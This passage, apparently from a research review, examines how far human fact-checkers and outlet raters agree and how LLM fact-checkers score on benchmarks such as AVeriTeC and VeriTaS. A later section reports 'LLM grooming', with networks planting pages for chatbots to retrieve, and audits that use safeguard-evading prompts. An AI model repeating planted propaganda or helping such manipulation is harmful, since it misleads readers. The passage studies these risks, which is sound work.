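Their own study sounds much more reassuring. They used software to match claims checked by PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that also covers rumours and scams, between 2016 and 2022. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact, and 521 of those (69.6%) had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

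| Reason for the difference | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes said "Unproven" where PolitiFact said "False", because of timing | 13 |
| The checkers contradicted each other | 1 |

The contradiction concerned a column in which Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

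Before these adjustments, the two studies had similar results, 64% and 70%. They leave different impressions mainly because Lee and colleagues then discounted disagreements they could explain. Some of their explanations are fair. For example, Snopes called it unproven that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack, and PolitiFact called it false three days later, when more was known. But the 59 differences in focus matter to anyone who uses the labels. Both checkers found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because office budgets had gone up. A reader learns the same facts from either article, but a program that has to predict the label can get the facts right and still be scored as wrong.

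The software matched claims by shared words, and people examined only the pairs whose ratings differed. A quarter of those pairs turned out to contain two different claims. Some of the 521 agreeing pairs probably do too, and got the same rating only because fact-checkers rate most of what they check as false.

Researchers have to align fact-checkers' rating scales before they can compare verdicts. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test set for automated fact-checking, notes that labels such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios" often combine several questions. It separates the questions of whether a picture or video is authentic, whether the claim presents it in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. Two checkers could agree on all four and still choose different labels.

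### Where the disagreement lies

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) looked at 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse. The Post's database included 77.4% of them. This overlap is far larger than the one Lim found because the Post tried to catalogue all of Trump's false or misleading statements and listed more than 30,000.

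The Post and PolitiFact both graded 109 of the statements, and the correlation between their grades was only 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on the statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to Half True statements seemed random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary grade, to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

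Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers nearly always agree on whether a statement is true or false, but disagree on how bad it is. The Post's database can't fully support the claim about agreement, because it contains only statements that the Post judged false or misleading. Their smaller comparison, which used a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements, is a fairer test. Snopes had checked 8 of those statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on any of them.

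All these agreement figures come from claims that somebody thought worth checking. In Lee and colleagues' data, only 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks were rated True or Mostly True, compared with 29% of Snopes's. The agreement figures therefore don't show how often checkers would agree about the ordinary sentences in a news article, which a rating program also has to judge.

A lopsided sample also makes raw agreement look better than it is. Suppose two checkers each label 80% of claims false and 20% true, at random, without reading them. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of claims. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

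kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the checkers agreed on 84% of claims, and 68% agreement was expected by chance, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

Recent studies show how much agreement depends on the claims being rated. In *TSVer* (2025), annotators checked claims against statistics tracked over time, such as a country's yearly figures, and chose one of four labels, reaching a kappa of 0.77. This version of kappa treats the four labels as equally likely by chance, so 0.77 corresponds to raw agreement of about 83%. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged claims from AI-written news reports, and their alpha was only 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.51. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN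 Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could read the same sources and reasonably differ on whether they support "most".

*NewsBench* therefore had its top tier of experts settle the reference verdicts. A fact-checker from that tier also reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A good share of a machine's apparent errors can thus be errors in the reference verdicts or cases with no clear answer. The review covered only one kind of disagreement, so it doesn't show that the AI was the better judge overall.

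Several professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* struggled to explain how they reach a verdict and mentioned gut feeling, although when pressed they pointed to the evidence. Poynter (2017), writing about an early version of Lim's study, called rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' standards may drift over time. Lee and colleagues found that some Snopes writers gave more extreme ratings than others, though they may have been covering different subjects. Some organisations, including the British charity Full Fact, avoid the problem by publishing a sentence or two instead of a label. That is probably better for readers, but it makes it harder for researchers to score a machine against the human verdicts.

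### Ratings of whole outlets

Agreement about outlets looks stronger. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement on the relative quality of outlets. The table below shows some of the ratings, rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The company Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles, and the last column shows how much eight professional fact-checkers said they trusted each site.

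| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The raters all put the New York Times well above Breitbart, and Breitbart above Before It's News. But they disagree about Common Dreams, a progressive site, which is close to the Times in one column and close to the bottom in another.

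A high correlation can hide this sort of disagreement. Suppose one rater gives seven outlets 0, 10, 40, 50, 60, 90 and 100 points, and another gives the same outlets 0, 10, 60, 50, 40, 90 and 100. The correlation is 0.95, although the raters rank the three middle outlets in opposite order. Readers most need ratings for those middle outlets, since few people need help judging the extremes.

Cut-offs cause more trouble. Researchers often follow NewsGuard's old guideline and treat outlets that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. By that standard, 80% of the outlets rated by the fact-checkers are unreliable, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. The choice of outlets explains part of the gap, since two-thirds of the 60 sites the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or fake. But the scales also differ, as the ratings of Common Dreams show, so the amount of "misinformation" a study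 finds can depend on which ratings it uses.

Lin and colleagues also combined the ratings into one score for each site. Many ratings were missing, so they produced several sets of estimates and kept the one in which the raters' scores correlated most strongly on average. That is a reasonable way to build a broad list, but it makes the correlations in the completed data poor evidence that the raters agree. The range of 0.32 to 0.86 is sounder evidence because it comes from the original ratings. Others have adopted the approach, including Science Feedback, whose *Consensus Credibility Scores* now pool expert ratings for 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries.

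The raters' agreement also reflects criteria other than accuracy. On its *LessWrong* page, Media Bias/Fact Check lists no failed fact-checks for that community blog but rates its factual reporting "Mixed", citing poor sourcing and writers who don't use their real names. According to *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026), the rater's separate credibility grade also takes account of how free the outlet's country is. Two raters who both value bylines and hyperlinks will tend to agree about such a blog, whether or not its posts are true.

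### Crowds against professionals

If ordinary readers could match the experts, ratings would be cheaper and harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few journalists. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether they could, using 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged, mostly because they looked false, were spreading widely, or dealt with politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. 1,128 Americans, recruited online, each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence.

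The three professionals agreed only moderately. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62 overall and 0.56 on political articles. When they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three gave the same answer for 49% of articles, and each gave a different answer for 9%. The researchers had discussed disagreements with them during a trial round and found that these reflected reasoned differences rather than carelessness.

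When readers also saw the publisher's name, the average rating from eight of them, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly below 0.62. With 22 readers, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62. Ten ratings per article cost about 90 cents.

This comparison flatters the crowd, though. The 0.62 is the correlation between one professional and another, while the crowd's 0.66 is with the average of three professionals, and an average is less noisy and so easier to match. If a fourth professional agreed with each of the three at 0.62, the correlation with their average would be:

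0.62 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.62) ÷ 3) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, a crowd of 22 does almost as well as one professional, which is impressive given that the crowd did no research.

The crowd also did worse when the professionals disagreed. When 26 readers rated two articles, one that most of the professionals had rated true and one that most hadn't, they rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when the professionals were unanimous and below 80% when they weren't.

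Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob*. Professionals and ordinary Americans evaluated 135 popular new articles from low-quality sites within 72 hours of publication. Two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), report in *A Modest Ox* that one professional matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds chosen at random or balanced by ideology stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, against 69.4% for professionals on the same articles.

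Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their articles all came from sites known for publishing false stories, while Facebook's included mainstream ones. Their readers saw new stories, whereas many of the stories in Allen and colleagues' study were months or years old. Their readers also got the full article, and a well-made false story may be more persuasive than its headline. Godel and colleagues' test is the closer match for a tool meant to flag new stories from doubtful sites. A program that gave the professionals' most common verdict 73% of the time on articles like these would do about as well as a professional.

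Averaging matters because individual readers' ratings are inconsistent. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found low agreement among online workers who judged political statements, and changing the rating scale also changed how they ranked the same statements.

### Could the raters share a bias?

All this evidence is open to Uscinski's objection that checkers with the same politics would agree even if they were wrong. *Fact-check?* (2026) similarly notes that if two AI models err in the same direction, their agreement overstates how often they are right.

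Defenders of the ratings can reply that raters chosen for political balance produce similar rankings. At least three Ad Fontes analysts, with left, right and centre views, rate each article, and they also put the New York Times above Fox News and Fox above Breitbart. Allen and colleagues' balanced crowds broadly agreed with the professionals. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary people's ratings of outlets tracked fact-checkers' assessments. The eight fact-checkers do not look like simple partisans of the left either, since they trusted the left-wing Common Dreams even less than Breitbart. This evidence makes it hard to believe that shared party loyalty explains the broad ranking.

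Balancing a crowd between Democrats and Republicans can cancel out equal and opposite errors, but not biases that both parties share. If both overrate an outlet by 10 points because they have heard of it, the crowd's rating will be 10 points too high, however many people take part. Familiarity seems to have this effect. Allen and colleagues note that people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they don't know, and in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-experts marked about 95% of mainstream outlets as trustworthy, probably because the outlets were popular. A balanced crowd could therefore give a poor rating to a new local paper with careful reporters.

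Not all the raters are independent, either. One of Lin and colleagues' six sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low in credibility, so agreement between the two means very little.

Party differences are hard to interpret. Democrats agreed with Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, though the sample was not nationally representative. Right-leaning sites also tend to score lower with NewsGuard. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) warns against attributing this to biased labelling, citing the quality of NewsGuard's database, but a critic would dispute that quality. Either pattern could arise because the raters lean left or because one side believes or publishes more false material, and further agreement among the same kinds of rater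 can't show which explanation is right.

Checking the claims again from original sources could show whether fact-checkers treat the two parties alike. Markowitz and colleagues tried this with ten statements that PolitiFact and the Post had both rated. The four researchers worked separately and did not use published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight statements. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false. Their verdicts supported the published ones, but ten statements, all from one president, are too few to show whether fact-checkers favor one party.

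## Tests of machines on individual claims

When fact-checkers disagree, a program can lose marks for a defensible verdict. It can also gain undeserved marks, because the fact-checkers' articles are on the web and the program may find them during the test or have been trained on them.

### One claim from start to finish

In a 2016 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that Bill Clinton had approved NAFTA, the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico, and that it was the worst trade deal in US history. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018), which describes a competition for programs that pick out sentences worth checking, uses the first half of that statement as an example.

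The program first has to find the claim in a transcript of hundreds of sentences. It should select the part about Clinton and leave out the part about the worst deal, which is an opinion. It may miss the claim or choose a trivial one, and people disagree about which claims are important. Most tests skip this step by starting from claims that fact-checkers have already selected. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), which uses PolitiFact's archive, acknowledges that this makes the task much simpler. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would do on a whole article.

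Next, the program has to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone. "He approved NAFTA" is useless as a search query until "he" becomes "Bill Clinton". The program also has to interpret "approved", because George H. W. Bush signed the agreement in 1992 and Clinton signed the law that put it into effect a year later. "Bill Clinton signed the NAFTA law" is true, but "Bill Clinton negotiated NAFTA" is mostly false, so a program that chooses the wrong wording will check the wrong claim even if every later step works correctly.

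The third step is to find evidence. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes searching for an existing fact-check of the same claim from searching for new evidence. A new search might return a page about Bush's signing ceremony, which seems to contradict Trump. A model can also miss the relevant passage on the right page. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models, tested on 1,913 Japanese claims, scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, a difference that is not visible in an overall score.

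The program then gives a verdict. "Supported" seems right here, though a checker using PolitiFact's scale might choose "Mostly True" because of Bush's role. Finally, the program writes an explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either verdict, and it may cite a page it found after choosing the verdict from memory. A reader therefore has to open the page to see whether it supports the verdict.

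Errors accumulate from step to step. If each of the first four steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the program completes all four correctly for only 66% of claims.

### From invented claims to real ones

ClaimBuster, which researchers described in 2017 as the first end-to-end fact-checking system, was best known for scoring sentences by how worthwhile they were to check. FEVER, released a year later, contained about 185,000 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A program had to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences and decide whether they supported each claim. This gave researchers plenty of training data, but the claims were invented for the dataset and the evidence came only from Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead used 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each with questions, answers and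 web evidence. Its annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.619.

AVeriTeC became the basis of a yearly competition in which a correct verdict counts only if the program also found good enough evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best of 21 entries scored 63% in 2024. In 2025, the winner scored 33%, compared with 20% for the organisers' baseline program.

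The scoring changed, so that drop is mostly not evidence of a decline in ability. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), the organisers had previously compared the wording of a program's evidence with the wording of the human evidence, and now used a language model to check whether the two contained the same facts. The 2025 winners reprint both sets of scores in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Under the old method, they would have come fifth out of seven, and the baseline program would have won.

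The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 0.5455, or 192 of the 352 test claims, and a baseline of 0.1136, or 40 claims. A program that called every claim false would have been right on 78% of them but scored zero, because it would have had no evidence. A correct verdict could also earn no points if the program supported it with good evidence that the human annotators didn't use. The winning score is therefore lower than the winner's plain verdict accuracy.

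Some of the saved web pages that the organisers supplied were blank, because of login walls, or contained only menus and cookie notices. The winning team noticed this and fetched the pages again with better software, which gave it 24.4% more text about the written part of the claims.

### Looking up an existing fact-check

Many people now check claims by pasting them into a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. They gave the models each claim and the name of whoever made it, and had them choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "Not enough information".

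Some models answered from memory, some could reason at length first, and some could search the web. The researchers also tried curated retrieval, which means giving a model passages from a chosen, trusted collection instead of open search results. Their collection consisted of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a search program picked the summaries closest to it and added them to the model's instructions. The table shows macro F1 scores, with six summaries in the last column:

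| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when answering from memory. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label on 27% of claims, fewer than the 31% it would have matched by answering "False" every time. Reasoning helped little, adding 0.06 on average when it raised the score. Web search helped OpenAI's models a good deal but made Google's slightly worse. Google's models almost never cited useful pages, so they probably did worse because they struggled to find them.

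The high scores in the last column show that a machine can find and apply an existing fact-check, but not whether it can make a new one. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims, the six summaries included the one for the claim the model was judging. The model only had to recognise that summary and copy its last few words. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and less by how they reason about it. That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it, because the models received the evidence and the answer together.

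The web-search scores have a similar problem. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in about 45% of their answers.

The models sometimes chose the wrong label even when given the answer. With six summaries, GPT-4o chose the right label 86% of the time and the small Llama model 41%. Even the best combination, GPT-4o with both web search and summaries, recognised only 64% of "Pants on Fire" claims and seems to have labelled most of the rest "False". When the search program failed to find the matching summary, the models often gave a verdict anyway instead of indicating that they lacked information.

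Looking up old verdicts is still useful, because politicians repeat themselves and rumours return. But a tool that does only this should tell users when it finds no match. This matters especially because an earlier experiment by DeVerna and others found that faulty machine fact-checks can make readers worse at judging headlines. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores when answering from memory are now mainly of historical interest. The design problem also affects any newer test that lets a model find the published verdict.

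### Claims less than a day old

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a system for checking claims too new to have a published verdict. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses a language model to judge the pages it finds, and combines the results. The operator sets how much of the evidence must support the claim before the system labels it "supported".

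Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. When the system required at least 25% of the evidence to support a claim, its F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the score was 0.87. With a stricter threshold of 75%, its precision was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with the system on about one in eight of the claims it called supported. A newsroom could use the strict setting on an ordinary day and a looser one during an election, when missing something matters more.

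This is one of the few tests that resembles a fact-checker's actual work, and the results are encouraging. However, the F1 scores cover only one verdict, and they depend heavily on how common that verdict is. If 70% of a set of claims are supported, a program that calls every claim supported has an F1 of 0.82. The precision of 0.88 is also more impressive if few of the claims were supported. And 174 claims from one week can't show how the system would perform during a war or an epidemic, for example.

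A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. A true scoop that only one paper has published and a story invented an hour ago may both lack supporting evidence. A rating tool that treated the two alike would penalize outlets for publishing true stories first.

Using existing test sets, Arya and colleagues also found that restricting the evidence to mainstream news raised such a system's macro F1 by 5.9%, discarding irrelevant pages raised it by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. However, the mainstream filter may exclude a careful local paper that was the only outlet to cover the event.

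### Answers the model has already seen

Most researchers can't hire seven fact-checkers, so they test models on old claims that have already been fact-checked. A model's training data may include those claims and the fact-checks. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that testing a model only on claims published after its training data ends solves just part of this problem.

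Researchers collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each one without searching. They compared the evidence in each model's article with the evidence in the human-written one. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the two sets of evidence were similar enough on three measures. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially contaminated.

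In December 2025, for example, fact-checkers examined a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough had done this in 2022, and the BBC had reported it. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. The models knew his birth year and that senators must be at least 30. (Strictly speaking, this shows only that he couldn't serve, since a 19-year-old can announce anything.)

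All six models did worse on claims their training hadn't covered, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The largest drop in macro F1 was 11 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash. A score that includes many claims covered in training therefore overstates how well a program will handle new events. "Contamination" is a slightly unfair word for this overlap, because a human fact-checker who remembered an event would use that knowledge too.

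A program checking an old claim may also use evidence published after the claim was made. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A program that checks the 2020 claim today can read everything written since. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured how much this helps. AVeriTeC's designers had tried to keep later evidence out, but 19% of the evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date reliably came after the claim. When they removed later and undated evidence, a model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.2%. They attribute about half of that drop to the loss of hindsight, because the model also had less evidence overall. On a second test set, where little of the evidence came after the claim, the effect was negligible.

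They also tested for memorised answers by hiding the names in 2,554 claims and asking the model, Qwen3-14B, to judge them without evidence. It recognised only 13% of the true claims, down from 42% with the names shown. Its overall accuracy fell by only three points, because most of the claims were false and it now called almost everything false. Lu and Setiawan take the drop in recognised true claims as a sign of memory. Memory surely explains some of it, but hiding names also makes a claim impossible to check. With both names hidden, for example, nobody could judge the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19.

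### How accurate models were in 2026

The best broad test of recent models comes from *VeriTaS*, which adds 1,000 claims from professional fact-checkers every three months. Its researchers tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, in many languages and often with pictures or video. The models could run up to five web searches per claim, and a filter removed pages from after the claim's date. The table shows how often each model correctly chose between acceptable, unacceptable and uncertain:

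| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% |

This is a large improvement in two years. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, came close to the best. Adding specialized fact-checking software made the best models slightly or much worse, depending on the software.

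Half of the claims are acceptable, but only about 0.3% of fact-checkers' reviews lead to such a verdict, so the researchers made up the difference by having language models rewrite false claims as corrected ones. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly less accurate on rewritten claims than on originals that were true, which suggests that the rewritten claims were not easier to spot. The date filter is a more serious worry, because Lu and Setiawan cite research showing that search engines' date filters let later pages through, so some models may have seen the answer.

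He and colleagues reported much lower scores. They kept only the 154 claims that none of their six models seemed to know about already, and let the models search the web. No model had a macro F1 above 0.56. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64%. Calling every claim false would have been right 68% of the time, though with a macro F1 of only 0.27.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the choice of claims. In He and colleagues' set, fact-checkers had found too little evidence to decide 19% of the claims, and a model had to recognise this to get them right. *VeriTaS* has almost no such claims. He and colleagues had also removed the claims that were easiest for the models. Their set is small, with only 19 true claims, so a mistake on one of them lowers recall by about five percentage points. The two results can both be right, because good models from early 2026,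 when given search, were correct about nine times in ten when a claim had a clear answer, and far less often when there was little evidence and the event was new.

Recent models also tend to rate claims too harshly. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared the judgements of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. The model correctly classified 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.70. Overall accuracy would hardly reflect the weaker result on true and mostly true claims, because 91% of the claims were false or mostly false.

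Most claims in a news article are true, so even a fairly accurate checker would flag many true claims as false. If 2% of the claims were false, only about one in six flags would be correct from a checker that was right 90% of the time. Claims that PolitiFact has selected are probably harder to confirm as true than ordinary sentences, so a real tool might do better than this, but it would have to do much better before its flags could serve as verdicts.

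Models do best when somebody else has found the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that a team in a 2026 competition on scientific claims scored 96.2% on the development set, by a measure that marks claims in pairs, using an ensemble that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The evidence came with the claims but, unlike in DeVerna and colleagues' study, it wasn't supposed to include the verdict. The team found that the order of the released items gave away the answers, and corrected for it. Scientific claims differ from political ones, but together with the *VeriTaS* results this suggests that finding evidence is now harder for machines than reading it. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high for current models.

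### Pages planted for chatbots to find

A program that depends on web search will sometimes find pages planted to mislead it. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to Musk's proposed site. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

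NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells AI companies data for avoiding unreliable sites and false claims. In an independent test, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less of a problem. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025).

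Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little from reliable sources. If nobody else has written about an invented event, the planted page may be the only one a chatbot finds. Maristany de las Casas (2025) also writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting such voids. The reader gets a false answer whether the cause is a void or grooming, but the remedies differ. Good reporting can fill a void, while grooming would call for changes to how companies train and filter their models. Thirteen prompts are too few to establish how common the problem is.

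NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots on false claims from many sources. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), its researchers ask about each of 10 false claims in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards would. The third approach tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, so the overall failure rate probably overstates the risk to a reader who just asks whether something is true.

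In August 2025, the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* also reports that the share of prompts they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every other answer corrected the false claim, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the failure rate rose from 26% to 35%, which is less than a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to companies' decisions to let chatbots answer more questions and search the web, and notes that these decisions also made some answers more accurate.

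When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January 2026, the failure rate was still above 28% (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026*, 2026). Each audit uses only 10 claims, so a few unusually persuasive ones can move the result by several points, and small changes between audits mean little.

Chatbots did "surprisingly well" in a more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), though some of the AI summaries that appear above search results warranted more caution. Journalists and two NewsGuard researchers wrote the 30 questions, which covered false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NewsGuard's involvement means this wasn't an independent replication, but the company sells protection against false claims, so it had no obvious reason to make chatbots look good.

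Deliberate manipulation may be a bigger concern for an automatic rating than the average failure rate, but none of these audits tested for it. Someone who wants to discredit one article only needs to make the program misjudge the claims in that article, and can choose a subject that few others have covered.

### The politics of the sources models cite

A search-based checker can also draw on sources that lean to one side politically. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites cited by the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to have high NewsGuard scores and to lean left. Both findings held when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, the most cited site.

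Here, "left" describes a site's audience, scored from −1 if only Democrats shared the site on Twitter to +1 if only Republicans did. PolitiFact itself scores −0.3. The score doesn't measure whether a site's articles are slanted, and government sites, such as the Centers for Disease Control's, are also among the most cited. The models may favour left-leaning sources, or they may favour sources with high reliability ratings, which Democrats happen to share more. Neither explanation will reassure conservatives who think those ratings are biased.

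In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly from the summer of 2025. The AI tools were no better than Google and Bing on credibility or political neutrality. Gemini often cited far-left sites, and Grok was the least neutral. The AI tools also cited fewer pages, about four per answer compared with ten on a page of search results, and 82% of Grok's answers cited none. The credibility and bias labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they depend on that site's judgement of what counts as the political centre. Many of the queries were about entertainment and sport, where a site's politics hardly matter.

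Neither study tested whether the political lean of the sources changes the verdicts. A model that uses only left-leaning sites may still report a budget figure correctly, but is more likely to be wrong about a disputed claim about the budget's effects. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same claims several times, sometimes with left-leaning sources and sometimes with equally reliable right-leaning ones, and counting how many verdicts change.

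## Tests of machines that rate whole outlets

Nakov and colleagues note that a program searching for evidence online needs an estimate of each site's reliability, the same estimate that readers want. The most ambitious attempt to produce such estimates came from Google in 2015.

### Checking a site's facts

Search engines had long judged sites largely by popularity. PageRank, for example, scores a page by the links that lead to it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) proposed scoring a site by its accuracy, meaning the probability that a fact it states is correct. Stating few facts does not lower a site's score.

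Google's software read web pages and extracted three-part claims such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". It had to estimate which claims were true and which sites were accurate together, because each estimate depended on the other. It started by assuming that every site was right 80% of the time and used that to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Then it set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeated both steps until the estimates barely changed.

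Suppose two sites say that a mayor was born in 1961 and a third says 1964. The method assumes that each site has a 20% chance of error, split evenly among ten possible wrong answers, so a site has a 2% chance of giving any particular one. If the software has read all three sites correctly, the odds of 1961 against 1964 are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 40 to 1. In the next round, this result raises the estimated accuracy of the first two sites and lowers that of the third.

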